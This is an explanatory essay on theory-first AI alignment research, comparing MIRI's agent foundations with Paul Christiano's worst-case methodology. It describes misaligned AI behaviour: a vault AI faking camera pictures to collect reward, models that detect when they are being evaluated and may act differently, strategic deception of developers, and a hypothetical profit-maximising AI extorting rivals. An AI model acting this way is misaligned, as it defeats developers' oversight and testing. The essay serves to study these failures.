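# Theory-first research on AI alignment: the programmes of MIRI and Paul Christiano

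## The problem both programmes try to solve

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Most people working on it do empirical safety research, in which they train, test and inspect existing machine-learning models. A smaller group does theory-first research, in which they look for an argument that a method would work before anyone builds and tests it. They usually aim to solve the full alignment problem, which covers systems of any capability, including systems whose work people can no longer check.

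Two theory-first programmes are much better known than the rest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, to learn what a reliable and alignable agent is. The researcher Paul Christiano assumes that powerful AI will come from machine learning and looks for ways to train it that would work even if the developers were unlucky. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded and now directs, continues his programme.

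The word "try" matters in the definition. A guard who wants to protect a diamond and gets outwitted by a thief has failed without being misaligned. A guard who only wants the owner to *believe* the diamond is safe is misaligned even on nights when nothing goes missing. Christiano uses "alignment" in this narrow sense. MIRI has asked for more: Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reserve "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which brings in competence and the choice of good goals as well. (Talk of what a system wants or tries to do is shorthand for the outcomes its choices steer towards across many situations. It implies nothing about feelings.)

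### Training, loss and generalisation

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that gap, called the loss. Two models that give the same outputs on every example have the same loss, even if they work differently inside. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to increase it. The reward likewise depends only on the results, whatever happens inside the model.

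Generalisation is how the model behaves on inputs that were not among its training examples. Developers need it, since a model that could only repeat its examples would be useless. But training directly constrains the model's behaviour only on the examples, and many settings of the weights can agree on every example and disagree on other inputs. The training procedure and the data determine which setting training produces, and for large models nobody can reliably predict the result.

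The first thing that can go wrong is value misspecification, a gap between the objective that developers give a system, or train it on, and what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which human evaluators wanted correct answers but their feedback rewarded persuasive ones. The feedback made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

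Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still played competently but ignored the coin and went to the old spot. A shift that only makes a system incompetent is a nuisance, and usually easy to notice. Alignment researchers worry more about a system that stays skilful but has learned to do something other than what was intended.

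### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced an example that illustrates both difficulties and that alignment researchers have reused ever since. In a simplified version, an AI system runs the doors, locks and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. The developers want an AI to do this because they don't know how to operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief. They can watch the vault through a camera, so after each attempted theft they give the system a reward of 1 if the picture shows the diamond in place and 0 if it doesn't.

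They train it on 10,000 attempted thefts. In every one of them picture and fact agree. Now compare two goals the system might have come away with, "keep the diamond" and "keep the picture":

| Outcome | "Keep the diamond" | "Keep the picture" | Camera reward | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, picture shows it | success | success | 1 | yes |
| Diamond gone, picture shows it gone | failure | failure | 0 | yes |
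| Diamond gone, picture still shows it | failure | success | 1 | never |
| Diamond safe, picture shows it gone | success | failure | 0 | never |

A system gets 10,000 points for stopping all 10,000 thefts and 9,700 points for stopping 9,700, whichever of the two goals it has. Training responds to differences in reward, and here the two goals produce no difference.

Later the system gains the ability to alter the picture, perhaps because it has become more capable or because someone has connected it to the camera's network. Suppose it now faces 100 new attempted thefts. It could prevent 90 of them, but it could fake the picture in all 100. With the goal "keep the diamond" it saves 90 diamonds and earns 90 points, while with the goal "keep the picture" it can earn 100 points without saving any. If developers kept training with the camera reward, they would push the system away from the goal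 they wanted.

The developers would have got the same model even if they had rewarded the right thing. Suppose they had sent a trusted inspector into the vault after each of the 10,000 training thefts and rewarded the system for what the inspector found. The inspector's 10,000 numbers would have been the same as the camera's, so training from the same starting weights would have produced the same result. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues an undesired goal although the specification was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from failures caused by a flawed specification and gives examples from several deep-learning systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise separates flawed specifications from cases where several goals fit the training data but lead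 to different behaviour on new data. The distinction is useful for assigning blame, but in the vault the same training run can be a case of either, depending on whether the 1s and 0s came from the camera or the inspector.

A better reply is to put some altered pictures into the training set and have the inspector score them 0. This works for every kind of alteration the inspector can catch, but not for those the inspector misses. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so that the picture never changes and every camera is working properly. More cameras would make such tricks harder, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many. But they object that this may stop working once the system's plans become sophisticated enough, and that nobody can say in advance when that will happen.

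### What a clean test record is worth

Developers could also test the system before relying on it. The 10,000 training cases don't count as tests, because training fitted the weights to them. Suppose the developers run 10,000 new attempted thefts, independent of one another and drawn from the same conditions, and the diamond survives all of them.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 independent tests is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% solves

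$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and stated it for $n$ above 30.

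A rate of 0.03% allows 300 failures in a million decisions. The true rate could be lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Whether 300 in a million is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. It would be excellent for a spam filter, but it gives little assurance about a system that makes millions of decisions and could do irreversible damage with a single bad one.

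The limit also rises if the developers try many versions and keep one that passes. With 100 candidate systems, the equation must use 0.05% instead of 5% for the guarantee to cover whichever one they pick. This raises the limit to about 0.076%, or 760 failures in a million. *ShiftGuard* (2026) shows this effect in image classifiers that answer only when a rule accepts the image. Its rules accepted 178 calibration images without an error. The rule of three would give a limit of 1.7%, but the study's limit is about 4.8%, mainly because it has to hold for every rule the method could have selected.

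All of these figures assume that later cases come from the same conditions as the tests. *ShiftGuard* disclaims any guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift. In the vault example, a system with the goal "keep the picture" would pass all 10,000 tests if it had no way to alter the picture during them. If it were then used in a setting where one decision in a hundred offered a way to fake the picture, and it took every chance, it would fail 10,000 times in a million, more than thirty times the limit. If every decision offered a way, it could fail every time. The test record would be the same in all these cases, so it places no limit on the failure rate once conditions change.

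### Why the full problem is harder

Developers of current systems cope with much of this by iterating. When they notice a failure, they correct the reward, add examples, and test again. This can work very well, but only if somebody recognises the failure and people can survive and correct it. The full alignment problem includes systems for which neither condition holds.

Capability matters because a stronger search finds solutions its designers never considered. Soares and Fallenstein point to a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, was set to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody had thought to forbid this. The same search could not have found this solution in a simulation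 that included only the features that seemed relevant. The algorithm was crude and its task was small, and a system much more capable than its designers would have far more unexpected solutions open to it.

As an AI becomes more capable, people also lose the ability to check its plans. In the original version of the vault, the AI chooses among long sequences of actions that are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge only the predicted picture. They can't label a plan as tampering if they wouldn't recognise the tampering when looking at the plan. Labelling it wrongly is worse than leaving it unlabelled, because the wrong label rewards the plan that deceived them.

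A system may also behave well because it is being tested. If the vault's AI can tell a staged theft from a real one, testing it on 10,000 staged thefts shows only how it behaves in staged thefts. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the distribution shift is the difference between testing and real use.

Current models have at least part of the ability this would require. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It measured the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, well above chance but well short of certainty, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The models were asked to make this judgement, which differs from habitually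 making it unprompted and acting on it.

Evidence on whether models act on a suspicion of being tested is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. In episodes where the reasoning of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, showed suspicion of a test, it acted unsafely 24% of the time, compared with 39% in the other episodes. But the study found no systematic influence on outcomes, and the two sets of episodes may differ in other ways (a contrived-looking hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution). In one case the model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then guessed that it was expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. Interventions are more informative than such correlations, but their results also conflict. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one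 group changed the rate of covert actions by inserting or deleting a model's remarks about being tested, while another group, working with openly available reasoning models, found small effects at most.

Nobody has shown that good test results generally come from models recognising the tests, but this explanation has already become harder to rule out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because it could not trust results from a model that so often said it was being evaluated.

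### Three meanings of independence from machine learning

People often describe theory-first research as "not relying on current machine learning", which can refer to any of three different positions. Arguments about MIRI and Christiano go wrong when people confuse these positions.

MIRI's researchers hoped to find principles for designing a mind from scratch, so that its designers would know why it reasons well and what it is aiming at. Such designers would want to write down a goal about diamonds and understand what makes an agent pursue diamonds rather than pictures of them, instead of training a vault system on camera rewards and hoping it learns the right goal. The risk is that someone builds powerful AI by other means first.

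Christiano accepts those other means. Since 2016 his starting point has been "prosaic AI", his name for powerful AI built by scaling known techniques, with no new idea about how intelligence works. The vault system is then a large trained network whose inner workings its developers understand poorly. Christiano refuses to rely on a favourable assumption about that network, such as that training will give it the goal "keep the diamond" because that goal is simpler or more natural. The assumption may well be true, but a method that needs it to be true doesn't count as a solution. This strict standard can rule out methods that would have worked.

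Whether researchers run experiments is a third, separate matter. A mathematician can prove without any experiments that a learning method works if future data resemble past data, but the proof depends entirely on the kind of favourable assumption Christiano avoids. Researchers who avoid such assumptions can still run experiments. Christiano and colleagues expected that moving from simple imagined cases to realistic models would eventually involve them. The Alignment Research Center later proposed several, including one in which researchers plant a hidden trigger in a small network and test whether a detection method can tell when the trigger, rather than the network's ordinary workings, has produced an output.

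## Three ways to test an alignment idea

Suppose someone proposes to fix the vault by training a second AI to study the pictures and warn the developers about tampering. An empirical researcher would build a small version, tamper with some pictures, and count the warnings. Christiano would look for a plausible situation in which the second AI misses the tampering, and would reject the proposal if he found one. Someone at MIRI would probably first ask what exactly it means for a machine to pursue a diamond. The second AI could catch 98% of the tampering in the experiment and still fail Christiano's test, and the person at MIRI could still be unsure what the 98% measured.

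### State the problem, then explain the solution

MIRI takes an informal question about very capable agents and tries to turn it into mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein chose questions that allowed immediate progress, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that would be risky to leave to an AI. They want designers who rely on a system to have a formal understanding of precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why they can expect that particular system to solve it. The second kind of understanding has to wait until somebody has a practical smarter-than-human system, so MIRI works on the first.

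Their model is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about Maelzel's Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that appeared to play chess. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In an algebraic problem each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry out the steps. In chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if the machine's own move did, the opponent's would not. Poe concluded that no mere machine could play chess. (He was right that the Turk was no machine player, since it had a man hidden inside.)

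Claude Shannon's 1950 account of computer chess supplied the idea Poe was missing. Each position is a point with a branch for every legal move, so the whole game forms a tree, and a machine can choose a move by working backwards from the ends. For example, White might have two possible moves. After the first, Black has one reply that loses for Black and one that wins. After the second, both of Black's replies lead to a draw. Black would answer the first move with the winning reply, so White should play the second. This method works even though no move is necessary, because the machine considers them all.

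No computer can build the whole tree for chess, but the tree explains what a practical program is doing. The program stops after a few moves and scores the position, which gives an estimate of what the full search would have found. A programmer can then ask how good the estimate is. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be quite difficult to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without the idea of a full search, and they want an equivalent for general intelligence.

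Chess is a favourable example, though, because checkmate has an exact definition and nobody has one for what people want from an AI. A formal statement can also be exact and wrong. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence that scores an agent on the rewards it observes. Soares and Fallenstein object that the highest scores would probably go to agents that seize control of their own observations, which is the goal "keep the picture" again. They found this flaw on paper, which counts in the method's favour, but the method gives no warning when everyone has missed a flaw. They also concede that in many cases applications came before the theory. They argue that some of the theory must come first where mistakes can kill people, but this does not show that the theory will be ready in time.

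### Look for a story in which it fails

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, starts from a machine-learning method that developers might use anyway and a candidate algorithm that is supposed to work about as well without "egregious misalignment", by which he means an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. The work then runs roughly as follows:

1. Tell a story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned system, or one too weak or expensive to compete.
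2. Add detail to the story. If it contradicts itself or something known about the world, throw it out, and note any fact about the world that the algorithm is now relying on.
3. If the story survives, change the algorithm or find another.
4. If no story comes to mind, make the algorithm more precise, since precise algorithms are easier to attack. If a fully precise algorithm still has no story against it, build it and see how it works.
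5. If every algorithm fails and no new ones come, try to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible.

Christiano counts the last outcome as a second "victory condition", because the argument would show what makes the problem hard and which extra assumptions a working method needs. Such an argument wouldn't have to mean disaster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, he said that even if no method could align arbitrarily sophisticated AI, some method might still work almost all the time.

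One of his own stories shows how the second step works. He was attacking a training scheme that requires people to understand the model's picture of the world, so he imagined a model that predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom, with no concept in its knowledge that a person would recognise. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the model could instead use a coarser description that is simpler than the human one and just as foreign to people, which raises the same difficulty without the contradiction.

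Christiano likes this way of working because it is fast. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and toy cases are fair game, since a worst-case method has to handle them too. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Two years earlier he had told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance. His main reason was that cleanly stated algorithmic problems are rarely possible but extremely hard. Most turn out to be impossible, and many of the others give way within a year, or ten, or a hundred. (Factoring large numbers is one of his exceptions.)

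Christiano acknowledges that alignment is not a cleanly stated problem. A computer scientist can write down every vertex of a hard graph, but a story about the world always leaves things out. He points to early cryptography, where people told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. This is some evidence that a vague method can become precise, but it is only one favourable case, and he says his estimate of the odds rests largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

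How strict the test is depends on what counts as "plausible". One reader of the essay proposed a scale of five standards. Developers might accept a method when someone can explain how it works, only when failure seems unlikely, or, like Christiano, only when nobody can think of a plausible failure. They could also require that no failure be logically and physically possible, or ask for a written argument, from concrete and very probable premises, that the method won't fail. The reader guessed that MIRI wants the written argument. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between his standard and the next stricter one, because researchers can keep going until the best remaining story of failure is obviously absurd. He considered the written argument a later stopping point, and expected experiments to increasingly replace theory on the way there.

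Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano knows when to give up on an algorithm. As early as about 2016, people had raised a hard case against one of Christiano's schemes, asking how someone who knows only one language could supervise a translation. Christiano answered that he treats a story of failure as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and that he could probably always have told one about that scheme. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. The rule therefore determines whether a method is finished, but whether an unfinished method is worth repairing remains a matter of judgement, and two careful people can disagree about it for years.

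Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected to the optimism. An early version of the essay called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky replied that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch code that avoids it. Christiano compared such misalignment to opening a compressed file that makes the computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. He thought this may well happen if programmers take no precautions, but that careful programmers should be able to prevent it whatever the mathematics of compression. He wouldn't expect engineers to build a bridge that no load could break. Much of his hope for a worst-case solution depends on deception being more like the file than the bridge, and neither man had an argument that settled whether it is.

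### Measure a failure and train it away

Empirical work starts from a measurable failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is an unusually clear example. It covers ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with prompts designed to get around a model's rules. For each failure, an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a model for about half an hour on a single processor. The agent tried to raise the model's scores on publicly available safety tests without reducing its general ability.

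Raising a score on a test used for development proves little, so Chen and colleagues then applied the best methods to a test they had held back, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. The team also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods did better. Empirical work like this succeeds when a failure becomes rarer, the improvement survives some change in conditions, and other people can check the numbers, and it provides faster feedback than any theory-first programme.

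The procedure needs a trustworthy measure of whether a fix worked. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because an objective test could provide one, and they contrast these failures with hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. Someone also has to design the test. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts this as conceptual research, although in practice it is closely tied to the experiments and is often the hardest part of them.

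When work is hard to check, a rising score can mislead. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) argues that AI systems have been getting better at making their work seem good faster than at doing good work. A test that rewards the appearance of good work will show progress whether the work has improved or only looks better. This may be part of why informed people disagree about current models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as doing better on several measures of alignment, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Good results from current models are compatible with that worry, because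 making a model 4.7 times larger is a much smaller change than moving to a model whose work nobody can check.

### The bet on prosaic AI

In 2016, Christiano argued for working on the alignment of prosaic AI, meaning AI built by scaling up known techniques. It was far from obvious then that scaling would be enough to produce very capable AI, but he gave it more than a 10% chance. He thought that was high enough to justify the work because researchers could start immediately. Someone could already write code that might produce very capable AI given enough computing power, but nobody could write code that would make it pursue its owners' wishes, and they wouldn't necessarily learn how by building the AI.

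Christiano gave the example of a company run by a reinforcement-learning system that maximises profit. While the system is weak, its shareholders benefit and the law restrains it. A much stronger one might sell cheaper goods, but it might also influence governments or extort its rivals. Developers could agree to handicap such systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else. Christiano therefore insists that a safe method be competitive, because people would have a reason to use something else if it made AI much weaker.

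Christiano argued that alignment research was worth doing in 2016 even though nobody knew what powerful AI would look like. Suppose the right method depends on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has a one-in-four chance. Researchers who work on that possibility now have a one-in-four chance of being right, so knowing the detail in advance could make them at most four times as productive. In general, if the most likely possibility has probability $p$, knowing the detail multiplies productivity by at most $1/p$. That is a real disadvantage of starting early, but a small one if waiting means starting too late.

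*Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026), a retrospective published ten years after Christiano's essay, calls the essay a foundational text and says its approach became roughly the field's default, although people forgot the arguments behind it. This matters because Christiano argued for studying machine learning without trusting it to generalise well. Much of the work now called "prosaic alignment" tests methods on current models but drops that caution about generalisation.

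MIRI accepted neither half. In 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI's researchers probably considered aligning prosaic AI "probably impossible". He said they also believed his schemes merely hid the central difficulty, while he wasn't yet convinced there was one. This is an opponent's summary, but MIRI's later statements are no softer. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's general statement of its position, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current understanding or methods.

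### Where MIRI and Christiano part ways

MIRI and Christiano agree on several points about the danger. Both think a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that very capable systems will by default gather resources and deceive their operators. Both also think that maximising a naively chosen objective usually gives a bizarre and bad result, and that patching one such result tends to produce another.

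MIRI also holds that when a question seems hopelessly muddled, it often helps to find the algorithm that would produce the confusion, which may reveal a simple principle behind something that looked messy. On this view, machine learning lets people skip that work. A network trained to guess whether mathematical statements are true might guess well, but how a reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved statements would remain hidden in its weights. If designers instead built a system that approximates an ideal procedure they understand, they could explain why it acts as it does. Without such an explanation, MIRI is suspicious of confidence that a system is aligned.

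Christiano suspects that good reasoning may be as messy as biology. For much of the history of AI, people tried to write down how thinking works, and systems that learned it did better. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, so he would rather find a way to turn whatever others invent into an aligned version that is just as powerful. He also doubts that this requires solving the problems MIRI works on. People help one another well enough without an exact theory of rational decision, and perhaps an AI could too.

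His plan has a logical weakness. MIRI needs one aligned design to exist. Christiano needs an aligned counterpart for every competitive technique that someone might use:

$$\text{MIRI: } \exists B\; \text{aligned}(B) \qquad\quad \text{Christiano: } \forall A\; \exists B\; \big(\text{aligned}(B) \text{ and } B \text{ nearly matches } A\big).$$

A single technique $A$ with no aligned match would defeat the general claim. The "for every" (a universal quantifier) makes the second claim much stronger, and may be the most likely reason for the plan to fail. But MIRI's pessimism also depends on a universal claim, because showing that nobody can align prosaic AI requires ruling out every method anyone might invent. Christiano compared this in 2016 to claiming that no one could ever break into a particular computer system. MIRI's own task is also harder than the formula suggests, because its design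 would have to be competitive and arrive in time.

Christiano's picture of research, in which a problem either gives way or reveals why it can't, fits one part of alignment very well. Suppose a classifier can tell new conditions from old ones. Let $R$ be the set of cases it labels "new". At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the old cases fall in $R$, and at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the new ones do. Now compare a model $f$ that behaves well everywhere with a model $g$ that is identical outside $R$ and fails on every case inside it. On $n$ cases drawn from the old conditions,

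$$\Pr(f \text{ and } g \text{ differ on at least one case}) \le n\varepsilon.$$

With 10,000 cases and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, this is at most 1%. So at least 99% of the time, the two models have exactly the same record, and no statistical method can use that record to tell them apart, even though $g$ will fail on at least 99.9999% of the new cases.

To guarantee how a system will behave in new conditions, researchers can obtain cases from those conditions, look inside the model, or assume something about which models training tends to produce. Empirical researchers often make such an assumption and gather evidence for it. MIRI hopes to know the system's rules of reasoning and understand why they are general, much as scientists can make sound predictions about galaxies nobody will visit. Christiano agrees that simple rules of reasoning can generalise like this, and an aligned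 system would need to learn them to keep up with its rivals. The two programmes could help each other here. MIRI might find an ideal procedure that is too slow to run, and researchers might use Christiano's methods to train a practical system to approximate it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, was more pessimistic than either side. Dai expected an aligned AI to take more resources to design, maintain and protect than one with a simple goal, for many untidy reasons. If so, researchers may find no fundamental obstruction even though the project is failing, and any impossibility result will cover only a small fraction of possible designs. This is a good objection to Christiano's second victory condition, which works best if the difficulty has a single clear cause.

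Dai also worried that people would still have to work out what they value, and that their opinions tend to drift apart because philosophical ideas are hard to check. Christiano replied that an AI doesn't have to answer the philosophical questions, only keep people safe and in control while they think. Dai answered that this protection might have to hold against a very long series of attacks by other AIs, any one of which could succeed, and that some philosophical questions might need answers sooner. Christiano regarded most of these as separate problems, which fits his narrow definition of alignment but wouldn't reassure someone who shares Dai's worry.

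### Theory without feedback

A more general criticism of theory-first research is that its concepts may have nothing to do with real AI systems. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says it is hard even to see how experiments would be relevant to this work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks researchers need to understand the information they already have rather than gather more. He compares the field to the theory of computation, where people could work out a great deal without experiments once they had the idea of a computing machine.

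An anonymous critic disagreed with the post. For every mathematical model that captures something complicated, the critic argued, a vast number of similar-looking models don't, and elegance is no guide to which are which. People remember Einstein's confidence in his theory but forget the elegant theories that were useless. The critic added that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, and that researchers can test their ideas on humans, who are generally intelligent and partly behave like agents, and on current AI models, which are easy to question. The critic asked why anyone should expect a theory of agency that applies to neither to apply to the first dangerous AI.

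Another reader, aysja, replied by listing ideas that came from first-principles thinking, including Turing machines, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a count of failures leaves out how valuable the successes were. The critic responded that researchers at least learn from a failed experiment that they should stop, and that physicists refined or discarded their theories by testing them.

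The list shows that important concepts can come from armchair theorizing, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of them to trust. Turing could prove theorems about his machines without building one, but whether a trained network is usefully described as an agent depends on the network. Other theorists share this doubt. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, asks whether agency is a good abstraction, and whether people move too easily between imagined superintelligence and today's language models. Altair is right that no current experiment can show how a superintelligence behaves. But an experiment could still show that a definition of agency fits nothing that exists, and researchers who can't imagine such a result will miss an easily obtained warning.

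This criticism applies less to Christiano, since each failure story is a kind of feedback, though it comes from the same few people who propose the algorithms. His imagined models are also very unrealistic. He accepts that no network will consist of a list of axioms and a procedure for drawing conclusions, but he expects capable networks to take some steps that resemble logical deduction. A method that fails on simple reasoning probably won't succeed on complicated reasoning, and he knows of no alignment method that works *because* a model is messy. This seems like a good reason to reject methods that fail in simple cases, but a weaker reason to accept those that succeed, and he plans to move from simple cases to complex ones before relying on any method.

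Some researchers argue that it may be too much to assume future systems will resemble today's chatbots, but that assuming only that they will be agents of some kind is too little to prove anything useful. They propose a science of deep learning that assumes only that future systems will be neural networks, and looks for general laws of how networks learn. One group of physicists, for example, found evidence that networks acquire skills as separate pieces, the most useful ones first. If that holds, a small and powerful "core of intelligence" is unlikely to appear suddenly late in training, because the network would have learned it earlier. Experiments can test this kind of work, and its results might still apply to larger models. It is also directly relevant to the choice between $f$ and $g$, which depends on what training favours.

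It can't determine what goal a system should have, and its laws may stop applying if AI systems design successors that work differently. Some people expect such a change sooner. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, believes that human intelligence depends on a different and more powerful learning algorithm than language models do. If someone builds AI on that algorithm, researchers will have to recheck every regularity they found in today's networks. A general theory of agents could still apply, provided that the new systems are agents as the theory defines them.

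## A theory of idealised agents

MIRI's 2014 agenda listed what a general theory of agents would have to explain. Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its designers give it, stating beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They called the first challenge "highly reliable agent designs", and most of the questions researchers could start on immediately belonged to it. Solving this challenge would produce an agent that people could at least align with *some* goal. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* records that the agenda was originally about "aligning superintelligence". MIRI put "agent foundations" in the title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one about machine learning.

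Work on reliable designs covered four topics: how an agent should model a world that contains it, what makes a decision good, how to reason about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet, and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself.

### An ideal agent outside its world

The closest thing to Shannon's game tree for general intelligence began with Ray Solomonoff in 1964. Solomonoff imagined a predictor that receives one bit at a time from an unknown environment and has to guess the next one. To make this a mathematical problem, he counted every environment that a computer program could simulate as possible, treated those with shorter programs as more likely, and scored the predictor on its guesses.

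Let $U$ be a computer that can run any program, and let $\ell(p)$ be the length of program $p$ in bits. The probability of seeing data that begin with $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 20 bits that predicts a 0 next and one of 23 bits that predicts a 1. The shorter program has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight, so the predictor gives the 0 a probability of 8/9. It also has a guarantee. If some 20-bit program predicts the environment well, Solomonoff's predictor never falls more than 20 bits behind it in total, however long the data run on. (Giving probability one half to what actually happens costs one bit.)

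In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions. At each step $k$ his ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, until a final step $m$. It chooses by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would respond to these actions with these observations and rewards. The alternating sums and maxima work like Shannon's tree, with the agent averaging over what the world might do and picking its own best action at every turn. AIXI is therefore a tree search in an unknown world, using Solomonoff's weights where a chess program uses the rules of chess.

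No computer can run this agent, but MIRI's researchers don't see that as a problem, since no computer can search the full chess tree either. The definition was useful for alignment because it described a very capable agent precisely enough for people to examine it and find out what was wrong with it.

### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain AIXI's main fault. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but MIRI wanted a theory of agents like Emmy.

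In AIXI's rule, each hypothesis is a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as an input, so no hypothesis describes a world in which a machine computes those actions. Such an agent can predict odd observations after someone damages its hardware, but it can't represent the damage as a change in how it will choose. A vault system that reasoned this way would poorly understand its own hardware, which is one of the most important objects in the vault.

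The true world is also missing from the hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and a world containing AIXI isn't computable. A less powerful agent has a similar problem, since an exact model of its world would include an exact model of itself. Solomonoff's guarantee about total prediction error still holds, because it only compares the predictor with the programs the predictor considers. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of simple statistics such as an average may be arbitrarily bad. The known proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

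MIRI called the missing theory naturalised induction. It would have to specify which worlds contain a given algorithm, how to weight those worlds by simplicity, and how to score an agent that is part of one. Scoring the agent on the state of the world instead of on its observations also requires ontology identification, which means finding what in the agent's world-model corresponds to the things its goal refers to.

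People had claimed for years that AIXI fails in certain ways, but with little proof. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state these failures exactly and prove that they occur. They focused on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence. This is a sensible target because most people trying to repair AIXI would start by letting it predict itself.

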